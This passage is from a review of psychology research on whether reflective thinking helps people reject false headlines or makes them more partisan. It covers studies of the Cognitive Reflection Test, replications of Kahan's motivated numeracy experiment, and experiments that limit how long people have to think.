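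The CRT was an even worse guide to who spots false headlines in one half of the Hungarian electorate. *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (Faragó, Krekó and Orosz, 2023) repeated Pennycook and Rand's first study in April 2021 with 991 people, representative of Hungarian adults who use the internet at least weekly. The headlines favoured Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, opposed him, or were non-political, like the claim that anyone can learn telepathy. Among opposition voters, reflective people were more sceptical of false headlines that favoured Orbán (−0.27) and slightly more sceptical of those that opposed him (−0.09).

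Among government voters, the correlations between CRT score and belief in political falsehoods were −0.02 and −0.01. These are close to zero, although Faragó and colleagues conclude that analytic thinking protects supporters of both sides. Government voters' scores did predict disbelief in non-political falsehoods (−0.18), and higher scores did not go with greater belief in either kind of falsehood. Faragó and colleagues suggest that years of disinformation in pro-government media had left these voters less motivated to think critically about the news. Another explanation is that reflective voters may check a false claim against what they remember and find support for it because they learned that information from the outlets that spread the claim. The study cannot distinguish lack of motivation from lack of good information.

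Reflectiveness has also been linked to better judgment in other places where propaganda is heavy. Faragó and colleagues cite a study in Ukraine in which more analytical thinkers showed better judgment, even among people who strongly favoured Russia. In the 16-country data in the previous section, people with higher CRT scores were also more sensitive to truth.

### The pooled evidence

Each of these studies used a few dozen headlines at most, so an unusual selection can skew the result. Sultan and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling raw answers from 31 American studies, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgments. Their search of the literature up to November 2022 returned 4,666 results, of which 21 articles met their criteria. They converted every answer to "true" or "false" and fitted a single signal detection model to all the data, which let them estimate discrimination ability and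 response bias together.

The model says how likely a person is to call a headline true:

z(probability of answering "true") = B + V × D

Here V is +½ for a true headline and −½ for a false one, assuming equal numbers of each. D is discrimination ability, or d′. B is response bias, with the opposite sign to c in the earlier formulas, so a positive B means a lean towards "true". Both D and B depend on the person's CRT score and on how concordant the headline is. Sultan and colleagues centred CRT score and concordance on their averages and divided each by two standard deviations. A CRT coefficient therefore gives the difference between someone one standard deviation below the average score and someone one standard deviation above it. The rest of this section calls them a low and a high scorer.

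| | Effect on discrimination ability | Effect on response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.36) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| More concordant headline | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| CRT score × concordance | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, the ranges that very probably contain the true values. The 0.66 is the largest effect of any trait in the model on the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, ahead of age (0.38) and party (−0.42 for Republicans compared with Democrats). High scorers are also more inclined to answer "false" to any headline. Concordance barely affects how well people tell true from false, but it makes them more inclined to answer "true". The 0.16 measures motivated reflection, meaning that concordance shifts the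 answers of high scorers more than those of low scorers.

When the voter reads a false headline that suits her party, a high CRT score lowers her belief through better discrimination and a general lean towards "false", but raises it through motivated reflection. The formula combines the coefficients to give the net effect. For a low scorer judging a false headline one standard deviation more concordant than average, B is 0.17 and D is 0.90, so z is 0.17 − 0.45 = −0.28 and she accepts it 39% of the time. For a high scorer, B is 0.06 and D is 1.58, so z is 0.06 − 0.79 = −0.73 and she accepts it 23% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table, for a person who is average in every other respect.

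| Headline | Low scorer accepts | High scorer accepts | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, concordant | 39% | 23% | −0.45 |
| False, discordant | 33% | 15% | −0.59 |
| True, concordant | 73% | 80% | +0.23 |
| True, discordant | 64% | 66% | +0.05 |

People who score high on reflection reject far more false headlines than low scorers do, whether or not the headlines fit their views. They also accept somewhat more true headlines, but almost all of that increase is in headlines that fit their views.

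### One dataset, two readings

The false concordant headlines support the lazy-thinking account. Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts that more reflective people will believe these headlines more, but they believe them much less. Even if each coefficient is set to the end of its interval least favourable to the lazy-thinking account, z still falls by about 0.25. At the published estimates, the sign would change only for a headline more than seven standard deviations more concordant than average, which is impossible on a seven-step scale with headlines on both sides.

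Reflective people are more accurate overall, but their answers are also more partisan, which someone who believes in identity protection could cite as support. Concordance shifts response bias by 0.21 among low scorers and 0.37 among high scorers, and the partisan gap for true headlines in the table grows from 9 percentage points to 14.

The two readings can both be partly right. The pooled data contradict the strong claim that analytic thinking makes people believe their own side's falsehoods, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that it corrects less when the conclusion is welcome. Analytic thinking comes closest to backfiring on true discordant headlines. The published coefficients imply that high scorers would accept these headlines less often than low scorers once the headlines were about 1.6 standard deviations more discordant than average. That is near the limit of the scale,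 and the intervals are wide enough that the crossover could be lower or higher. Reflective Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk may have shown this reversal.

Sultan and colleagues themselves urge caution about the 0.16. The effect is small. Earlier studies disagreed about it, and studies with large, representative samples failed to find it, which is awkward because a small effect should be easiest to detect in a large sample. Researchers have also measured the ability in question in different ways, including numeracy, scientific literacy, education and intelligence, so they may not all have been studying the same thing. (Motivated numeracy has a literature of its own, which the next section takes up.)

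Familiarity is another reason for doubt, since concordant headlines may be better known. In the six studies that asked about it, familiarity had an effect of 1.03 on response bias, more than three times that of concordance. The main model left it out because so few studies had measured it.

The coefficients are also consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve motive. Low scorers may simply answer less consistently, because they read quickly or guess more often. Their answers would then depend less on whether a headline is true and less on whether it suits their party. If consistency were the only difference between low and high scorers, both effects should grow in the same proportion, and they do. Discrimination ability rises from 0.86 among low scorers to 1.52 among high scorers, and the effect of concordance on response bias rises from 0.21 to 0.37, an increase of about three-quarters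 in each case. The match may be luck, since the interval around the 0.16 increase in the effect of concordance would allow growth of anything from about 40% to 140%. Pennycook and Rand also have evidence against the crudest version of this explanation, that low scorers click at random. They found similar results when they scored the CRT by how many tempting wrong answers people gave, which random clicking would not produce. But their check does not rule out careless reading.

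Eight of the 31 studies had no CRT scores, so Sultan and colleagues filled these in with the average. They used GPT-4 to classify the headlines' political slant, after finding that it agreed with existing classifications 88% of the time. They also left out political independents, because their model defines concordance by party.

### What a test score cannot show

The 0.66 difference between low and high scorers comes from comparing different people, so knowledge of politics may account for part of it. Pennycook and Rand adjusted for education and age but not for political knowledge, and they say it is unclear whether the disposition to think or the ability to think produces the correlation. Conditions unrelated to reflection can matter nearly as much. In a separate analysis by Sultan and colleagues, participants from Mechanical Turk discriminated better than participants from Lucid by 0.60.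 Sultan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may differ in how engaged they are and how much they have practiced such tasks.

These studies did not observe people deliberating. A high scorer might reject a false headline after long deliberation, or because she noticed at once that the source was odd. Sultan and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear and list several possibilities, including more effort, better rules of thumb and better recall of useful cues. Roozenbeek and colleagues recorded how long people took over the headlines, and slower people were, if anything, slightly worse at telling true from false (−0.08). Time spent is a poor measure of deliberation, since slowness may reflect distraction or difficulty. The result therefore doesn't show that taking longer does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that more accurate people take longer.

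Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, reviewed 87 articles and concluded that analytical thinking protects people only when they direct it at whether a claim is true. Anger or group loyalty can stop people from thinking, but it can also bias their thinking. Kwek and colleagues doubt that scores on puzzles with one right answer show how vulnerable people are to false news, because these puzzles test whether people correct mistakes they have no stake in.

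The most serious gap is that Sultan and colleagues included only studies in which people rated each headline once. A person who rejects a false headline in such a study may never have believed it. The studies therefore measure how well people resist being misled, but the voter already believes the headline about the senator and needs to recover from the mistake. A reflective person who fell for a headline might be the quickest to notice her mistake or the best at defending it, and we cannot tell which from a single rating. To find out, researchers have to get a first answer from people and then change how long they think, as the experiments on thinking time do.

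## Are more able people more biased about politics?

Partisans are more likely to read a piece of evidence correctly when it supports their side. Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts that this bias is strongest in the most able partisans. The experiment most often cited for this claim dates from 2013, and most independent teams that tried to repeat it did not find the same pattern. In the test that best answers the original team's objections, more able people were more accurate whichever side the evidence favoured, but no more or less biased than others.

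### Surveys of knowledge and disagreement

If the parties disagree about facts because people know too little, the gap should narrow among those who know more. Surveys on divisive issues often show the opposite. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) cites several in which the people who understood science best were the furthest apart on issues such as climate change and nuclear power, including a 2012 study by Kahan and other co-authors. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) reported that partisans with more education or science literacy held more polarized beliefs on controversial scientific topics.

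Few facts divide people this way. Americans of both parties agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect knowledge to bring people closer to the evidence on such questions.

A survey cannot show why knowledgeable partisans are further apart. They may be using their ability to defend their party's position, as Kahan believes. But they may also know better what that position is, or have read more sympathetic media. *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021) describes research in which people with greater verbal ability had more polarized responses to the pandemic, possibly because they chose partisan media. If so, the arguments they remember would favour their side even if they weighed each one fairly.

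Kahan's 2013 experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to observing the reasoning itself. High scorers were more inclined than low scorers to credit evidence that suited their politics and to dismiss evidence that did not. According to Kahan and colleagues, the evidence was not numerical, and it was complex enough that a casual reader might miss which side it favoured. High scorers may have worked harder to explain away evidence they disliked, or they may only have been more likely to notice that it went against their politics.

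### A table that tempts people into the wrong answer

To test whether skill makes bias worse, researchers need a problem that takes skill to solve and has a correct answer. Kahan and colleagues used a small table of invented data. The survey company YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for them in spring 2013. Participants first took a nine-question numeracy test, and their average score was 3.7. Each participant then read about one fictional study. In one version, a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns, and researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban.

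| | Crime rose | Crime fell | All cities | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to have an increase or a decrease in crime than cities without one. The last column shows the correct answer. The share of cities where crime rose was about 9 percentage points lower among those with a ban, so these data favour the ban.

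Most people take one of two shortcuts, and both lead to the wrong answer. Some look along the top row, see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and conclude that the ban raised crime. They ignore that crime also rose in most cities without a ban. Others look down the first column and compare 223 with 107, although the study included more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

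The researchers then gave other participants the same numbers with the column headings swapped. Crime now fell in 74.8% of cities with a ban and in 83.6% of cities without one, so the correct reading was that the ban made things worse, while both shortcuts suggested that it worked. A Democrat who favours gun control would therefore like either the shortcut answer or the correct one, depending on which version she saw. Two further versions, which had no political side, used the same four numbers to describe whether patients' rashes got better or worse with or without a new skin cream.

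### What numerate partisans did

Across all four versions of the problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random. With the skin cream, numeracy helped as expected. Only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, but 75% of the top tenth did. With the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

The difference came from partisans whose side the data did not support. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people one standard deviation to the left and right of the political centre. Partisans who had answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it went against them. Among those who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

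| Reader | Correct answer | Suits her politics? | Gain in accuracy from higher numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Ban cut crime | Yes | 32 points (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban raised crime | Yes | 21 points (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban raised crime | No | 11 points (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban cut crime | No | 3 points (±16) |

More numerate people did about 27 points better on average than less numerate people when the correct answer was welcome, but only about 7 points better when it was unwelcome. The partisan gap was therefore 20 points wider among the more numerate, at 45 points rather than 25. The margin of error on that increase is 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

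Even in these results, numerate partisans were no worse than others at accepting unwelcome data, but their skill helped them much less than it did with welcome data. Kahan and colleagues explain this by saying that hard thinking is tiring and people do it only when they see some advantage in it. If a numerate Republican glances at the table and gathers that the ban cut crime, she has a reason to look again, and the skill to discover that it did not. If she gathers at first that the ban raised crime, she is satisfied and stops. Less numerate people lack the skill to find the right answer by looking again, which is why they did poorly even when that answer suited them. If they had simply been choosing their party's answer, they would have done as well in those cases as numerate people.

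Glüer-Pagin and Spectre distinguish when people think from how they weigh evidence, and this explanation is about when they think. If it is right, the numerate partisans who misread the table stopped thinking too soon, so the experiment is weak evidence that thinking longer would entrench the voter's false belief about the senator.

### Weighing a rival reading of the table

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, used the same kind of table, but in part of the study participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before they answered. This is close to making people keep thinking. Highly numerate people were then more likely than less numerate people to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman suggest that numerate people are biased when they produce their own answer but not when they evaluate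 reasons for one.

That fits Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, and it suggests that the voter would gain more from hearing a friend's innocent explanation for the senator's money than from thinking alone for ten minutes.

The sample was too small to provide strong evidence, however. Ballarini and Sloman also wrote that they had "failed to replicate" the original effect, because without the rival interpretations their numerate participants were no more partisan than the rest. In an e-mail exchange reproduced in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan argued that the study had too few participants, and too little variety in their politics and numeracy, to provide any evidence about his result. Sloman conceded that they could have had a larger sample and more conservatives, and that "conceptual replication" was a better name for what they had attempted.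 But he stood by the finding, pointing out that each participant had solved several problems, which gave them more data on each person.

In a guest post on Kahan's blog, Mark Brandt explains why giving each participant more problems doesn't make up for having too few participants. Repeating the task makes it easier to compare kinds of problems, but the question here is how numerate people differ from less numerate ones, and liberals from conservatives. Answering that requires many different people. Ballarini and Sloman began with 66 students, of whom 1%, or about one person, were conservative.

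### Later attempts to repeat the experiment

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the effect again. Nurse and Grant then found it in 504 Australians, using data about climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the Australian study as the only independent success, along with six failures and three mixed results.

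| Team | Participants | Topic | Did the partisan gap widen with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Same as the original | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students, before exclusions | Several | No |
| Baker and others | 1,202 people on Mechanical Turk | Gun control and three other issues | No |

Such counts depend on how each team defines the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 people, most of them British, a table about whether stricter border rules reduce radicalization among immigrants. Participants were more likely to misread the table when it contradicted their political outlook, so Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect. Motivated System 2 reasoning also predicts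 that this tendency will be stronger among more numerate participants, but it was not (P = 0.72 on one measure of political outlook and 0.87 on another). Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failed replication. Connor and colleagues also list as successes two earlier American studies, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, that Stagnaro and colleagues do not mention.

Connor and colleagues ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also asked everyone to spend about ten minutes researching medical treatments or immigration policy online before seeing the table. Overall, 43% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the original experiment. The research did not visibly help, although the study had no comparison group that skipped it.

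In 2020, Baker and others gave each person six problems of varying difficulty. More numerate people did better on every kind of problem, and the partisan gap was about the same at every level of numeracy and difficulty. By an oversight, though, one of the two shortcuts always led to the correct answer. A numerate partisan who stopped early at a shortcut she liked would therefore still be right, so the study did not fully test Kahan's explanation. People also gave partisan answers to easy problems, which his explanation doesn't cover. Some of them may have been reporting what they believed about gun laws instead of what the table showed.

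Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. The study found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, according to Yu and Opfer (2024) in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

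### A representative sample of Americans

Kahan and Peters also replied that the sample must represent ordinary Americans as well as being large. This is reasonable, because volunteers on crowdsourcing sites tend to be more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. A study with few conservatives or few people of low numeracy has little chance of finding a pattern that depends on comparing these groups with others.

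To meet the demand, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits members from a national sampling frame instead of accepting whoever signs up, and checked with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. In January 2022 they gave 2,355 people the same four numbers that Kahan and his co-authors had used, on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

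People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer agreed with their politics, so the experiment did detect partisan bias. More numerate people were also more accurate. The same increase in numeracy went with a gain of 11.1 points when the answer agreed with their politics and 11.0 points when it conflicted with them. The estimated extra effect of agreement among more numerate people (the interaction) was 0.2 percentage points, and a difference at least that large would turn up by chance 94% of the time (P = 0.94).

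For gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything reversed. Concordance added 19 points to accuracy among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and its interaction fell short of statistical significance (P = 0.069). With about 470 people on each issue, neither result means much alone, and one would expect two small deviations in opposite directions if the true interaction were close to zero.

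The later study came nine years after the original, and the politics of guns may have changed in that time. Its partisan effect of 9.3 points was also much smaller than the gaps of 25 and 45 points in 2013, though the 9.3 points is an average over the whole sample, while the 2013 figures are predictions for people well to the left or right of centre. Neither difference is a reason to prefer the earlier finding about numeracy. The later study had twice as large a sample and covered more issues.

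Ability did not remove the bias, however. More and less numerate partisans lost about the same amount of accuracy when the data went against their side.

### Protecting a group or trusting a prior belief

Even if the original result had held up, it might not have shown that able people protect their identities. Stagnaro and colleagues describe a 2021 argument by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand that people who reason well may rely more heavily on what they already believe about a topic. Since Democrats and Republicans believe different things about gun laws, this would look like party loyalty.

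A 2013 result suggests that prior belief does affect how people read the table. Someone with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban raising crime than when they showed it cutting crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political outlooks already doubted that a ban would work.

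Relying on a prior belief can be sensible when a person is unsure of her arithmetic. The following numbers are an illustration and come from no study. Suppose a reader works through the table and concludes, correctly, that the ban raised crime. She knows that she gets such problems right 70% of the time, and before she saw the table she was 80% confident that a study like this would show the ban cutting crime. The chance that her reading is correct is then

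(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

She does best to assume that she made an arithmetic mistake and answer that the ban cut crime. A reader with the same skill who was only 60% confident beforehand has a 61% chance of being correct and should keep the answer she calculated. It makes sense for a person to overrule her calculation when she is surer of her prior belief than of her arithmetic, even if she isn't considering her party. Ability would then increase the partisan gap only if numerate people's opinions were firmer than other people's by enough to outweigh their better arithmetic.

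If identity protection is the right explanation, people would defend a planted belief only when it suits their group, but if the explanation is deference to prior beliefs, able people would defend any planted belief they had accepted.

Researchers can separate the effects of party and prior belief by measuring both. Stagnaro and colleagues did so and found that people were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief. Controlling for prior belief reduced the effect of political concordance only from 9.3 points to 8.1. More numerate people relied no more on their prior beliefs (P = 0.80) or their identity than others did. Surveys measure prior beliefs imperfectly, though, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may be due to prior belief.

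Yu and Opfer found a different result among 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk. When they sorted participants by political identity, numeracy did not increase bias, although a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. When they sorted participants by prior opinion, numeracy did increase bias. More numerate people were more accurate when the data confirmed what they already thought, and the published coefficients imply that they were less accurate when the data contradicted it. The same pattern appeared for the skin cream, on which the parties had no positions. In this sample, party correlated only weakly (0.24) with the view that gun control increases crime.

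Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence in this literature that ability can entrench a belief, and it points to prior belief as the cause. I would not rely on it, because Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis and the data show signs of careless answering. Many participants claimed to have a definite opinion about whether an unknown skin cream would make rashes worse. In the versions where the correct answer was a decrease in crime or in rashes, numerate people did worse than others overall, which no theory in the debate predicts.

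Two other studies that measured beliefs directly did not find that ability made bias worse. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed samples of 556 and 1,198 people in the UK two invented studies, one in which stricter regulation reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which it increased them. People tended to interpret the data in line with their existing opinion of such regulation, and numeracy made no difference to how strongly they did so. More numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies pointed in opposite directions. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs they would hold if they had applied Bayes' rule without bias. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to this benchmark than low scorers, and there was little evidence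 that they departed from it further in the direction of their politics.

### Recent evidence, and a simpler way to present the data

The most recent test, *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), uses news messages instead of tables. In this preregistered study, 504 people in the UK rated a total of 4,963 messages. Participants favoured information that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. The link between this bias and cognitive reflection was probably small, and on political topics it was more likely negative (more reflective people were less biased) than positive. The pooled American headline studies lean slightly towards more reflective people being more biased. Since both estimates are small and come from different countries and methods, reflective people are probably about as partisan as everyone else.

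A clearer display can also improve people's reading of unwelcome data. Yu and Opfer showed some of their participants the four numbers as two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients, with the increases shaded red and the decreases green. Readers could see which line had more red without working out the proportions. On the first problem people saw, 56% of those with the lines answered correctly, compared with 43% of those with the table. The lines helped about as much with gun control as with skin cream, so they seem to have made the arithmetic easier without making people less partisan.

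## Experiments that give people more or less time to think

People who have to judge a headline within a few seconds believe more false headlines than people who can take their time, but they favour their own party by about the same amount. Because these results come from experiments, they support the lazy-thinking account better than test scores can. However, most of the experiments reduced thinking time rather than adding it. In two of them, people who doubted climate change found misleading arguments more convincing when they had time to think.

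### Why a time limit can show cause

High CRT scorers may reject more false headlines because they know more or have better first guesses, rather than because they deliberate. Randomly assigning people to hurry avoids this problem, because the hurried and unhurried groups then have about the same mix of reflective, partisan and well-informed people. If the hurried group makes more mistakes, hurrying caused the difference.

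Some people can deliberate a little even in seven seconds, so many researchers add a mental load, a second task that occupies the working memory needed for deliberation. Participants usually memorize a pattern of dots before they see the item and try to recognize the pattern after they answer.

In a two-response design, people answer each item quickly, usually under cognitive load, then see it again and answer with no time limit. Because the same person gives both answers, differences in knowledge or politics between people can't explain a change. But the quick answer always comes first, so by the time people reconsider, they have already seen the item and committed to an answer. Researchers therefore often add a separate group that answers only once, with no time limit.

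Discarding answers that break the rules can bias either comparison. Bago and colleagues had planned to drop any answer for which the participant misremembered the dots, but found that high CRT scorers remembered them slightly better (a correlation of 0.11). Dropping those answers would have made the hurried participants look more reflective than they were. They kept the answers, and the results were much the same either way.

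### Seven seconds and five dots

The main study by Bago and colleagues had 1,012 participants from Mechanical Turk, about 600 of whom answered twice and 400 once. Each judged 16 real headlines from social media, four for each combination of true or false and pro-Democratic or pro-Republican. Participants answered yes or no to whether each headline described "an event that actually happened in an accurate way".

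The participants who answered twice began by memorizing the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then had seven seconds to read the headline and answer, the average time that 104 people in a pre-test had needed just to read a headline. Afterwards they saw the headline again and answered without the memory task or a deadline.

Participants believed false headlines less in their second answer than in their first, while their belief in true headlines did not fall. The published coefficients imply that thinking cut the odds of calling a false headline accurate by about a third and changed the odds for a true one by only about 2%. Participants believed concordant headlines more than discordant ones, and this gap did not change detectably between the two answers (b = 0.004, P = 0.96).

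The motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts that thinking longer will increase belief in false headlines that match people's politics, but belief in them fell. The result for the partisan gap is less decisive than it looks from the P value alone. The initial gap on false headlines was only about 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.16 to 0.17. The data are therefore consistent with thinking closing four-fifths of the gap or widening it by three-quarters.

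High CRT scorers were better at telling true from false in their hurried first answers, and the gap widened in the second answers. The test-score studies therefore partly measure better intuition, which an unreflective person cannot gain by spending longer on a headline.

### What a hurried answer leaves behind

For some headlines, reconsidering a hurried answer did not fully undo the effect of the hurry. In a pre-test with 623 people, Bago and colleagues used headlines with no political slant and measured, in log odds, how well people separated true from false. They compared a group that answered once with people who gave a hurried answer and then a second one with unlimited time. The hurried answers scored 0.61 lower than those of the group that answered once, and the second answers still scored 0.23 lower (P = 0.018), so reconsidering recovered only about three-fifths of the loss.

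The main study found the same pattern for discordant headlines. People who first answered in a hurry and then answered again believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, than people who answered once without time pressure. For concordant headlines, the second answers were no worse than those of the unhurried group.

The voter's headline suits her party, and the evidence that a hasty first reading does no harm in such cases is too weak to rely on. The difference between concordant and discordant headlines rests on a three-way interaction with a P value of 0.037, and Bago and colleagues say only that there seems to be something unusual about concordant headlines.

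The carry-over has at least two possible explanations. People may stay close to an answer they have just given, which psychologists call anchoring, or they may put little effort into a question they feel they have already dealt with. Either way, thinking before answering helped more than thinking afterwards. This matters for manipulation because a person who has already been misled can only think afterwards.

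Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, limited how long people could read a story but not how long they could think about it. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three phone notifications a day, each leading to a story that the BBC or the German news site Tagesschau had just published. The students saw the original, a paraphrase by GPT-4 or a version in which GPT-4 had inserted misinformation. About half the time, the story disappeared after seven seconds and the questions followed. Otherwise, it stayed on the screen beside the questions.

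The students rated false stories 0.22 points more accurate, on a five-point scale, when they had only seven seconds to read them. Their ratings of true stories did not change significantly. Unlimited time to answer did not make up for the hurried reading. The voter is in a similar position during her ten minutes, because her friend has asked her to put the phone away, so she can no longer check the headline for oddities.

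The experiment can't show how much thinking the students did before they answered. Stories ran to as many as three sentences, so some students may not have finished reading. If so, the result is partly due to unread text. Shevchenko and colleagues also told participants after each judgment whether the story was true, which may have made them warier as the fortnight went on. The sample was small, and 96 of the 110 participants were women, but unlike participants in the other experiments in this section, they judged fresh news during their ordinary day.

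### Hurry and partisan leaning

When participants in the 2020 experiment thought longer, their belief in false headlines fell, but their belief in true ones did not rise correspondingly. In signal detection terms, they became better at telling true from false and also readier to answer "false". Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They used a time limit alone, without also giving the hurried participants something to memorize.

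The 760 American participants each judged 32 headlines and earned five pence for every correct answer. Half had to answer within six seconds or lose the payment for that headline. In a pilot without a time limit, the median response time was 6.9 seconds.

Time pressure lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and discrimination ability from 1.44 to 1.17, but it did not credibly change response bias.

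| | Accepts a false headline | Accepts a true headline |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13% | 63% |
| Six seconds | 18% | 60% |

Time pressure made people worse at judging true headlines as well as false ones. The general shift towards disbelief in the 2020 experiment may have come from the dots or from the repeated question, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Political concordance made people more willing to answer "true" by 0.21, and this effect differed by an estimated 0.00 between the hurried and unhurried groups, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08. This estimate is more precise than the one from 2020. The interval is consistent with time changing the partisan lean by about two-fifths, but not with time creating or eliminating it.

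One result fits Kahan's theory better. Among people with no time limit, concordance swayed high CRT scorers more than low scorers (0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22), which is motivated reflection. Under time pressure, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, as one would expect if able people need time to reason their way to their party's conclusion. But the effect did not credibly differ between the two groups (−0.10, interval −0.24 to 0.05), so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

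Headlines require little reasoning, but Kahan's claim was originally about evidence that takes some work to interpret. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave 1,207 Swedes a task much like Kahan's table of gun laws, some under time pressure. The numbers described the effect of refugee intake on crime, or of gender quotas on company profits.

People who thought of themselves as Swedes first were 14 percentage points less likely than self-described world citizens to interpret the data correctly when crime had fallen after refugees arrived. Those who valued equality over liberty in the labour market were 13 points less likely to interpret the data correctly when companies with quotas made less profit. Time pressure did not affect either bias, so the results support neither the view that extra time helps people rationalize nor the view that it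 helps them overcome their politics. More numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas, which adds to the mixed evidence on ability.

### Thinking with mistaken beliefs

In the evidence so far, thinking longer improves judgment a little and does not change partisanship. Climate change is a harder case, because some people hold a mistaken belief about it before the experiment begins. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, gave Americans six arguments to rate, half supporting the view that humans are warming the planet and half opposing it. One opposing argument was that twentieth-century warming was within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. Some participants had to memorize dots and respond within 28 seconds, while the others had no constraints.

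The researchers ran this experiment twice, both times recording each person's party and prior beliefs about climate change. Most Republicans in the samples accepted that humans cause climate change, so party and belief overlapped less than one might expect. Time to think did not increase the effect of party (P = 0.77 and 0.79), but it greatly increased the effect of prior belief. The table shows by how many points agreement with the opposing arguments rose or fell when people could think freely.

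| Group | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in human-caused climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Republicans who accepted the science became more critical of the opposing arguments when they had time to think, just as believers in general did. If they had been protecting their party identity, they should have become less critical. Deniers moved further from the scientific consensus. Only about 15% of participants were deniers, so the estimates for them are imprecise, but the effect was in the same direction in both studies.

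Free thought did not change how much people agreed with the arguments that supported the consensus. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments before and already knew what they thought of them. They asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was, and found that thinking tended to strengthen the influence of prior belief more when an argument was less familiar (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments).

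They interpret the whole pattern as people honestly checking new claims against their existing beliefs, which is reasonable when people can't verify the claims themselves. They concede that people rationalizing their existing opinions could produce the same data. But they think the familiarity result counts against this explanation, because people who are rationalizing should defend a belief most strongly where it is best established.

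The distinction is of limited help to someone who has been misled. In the earlier illustration of thinking as retrieval, a person whose memories mostly favour a false claim becomes surer of it the longer she thinks, whether or not she wants it to be true. The deniers did something similar when they weighed a new argument. If a newly planted belief works the same way as a long-held one, the voter who has accepted the story about the senator will find the next false story about him more plausible after thinking it over. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments planted a belief.

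A study of conspiracy theories got a different result. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2022) tested whether thinking helps people distinguish official explanations of events from conspiratorial ones. It compared the answers of people who responded once, without time pressure, with the hurried first answers of people who responded twice, because anchoring can distort comparisons between one person's two answers.

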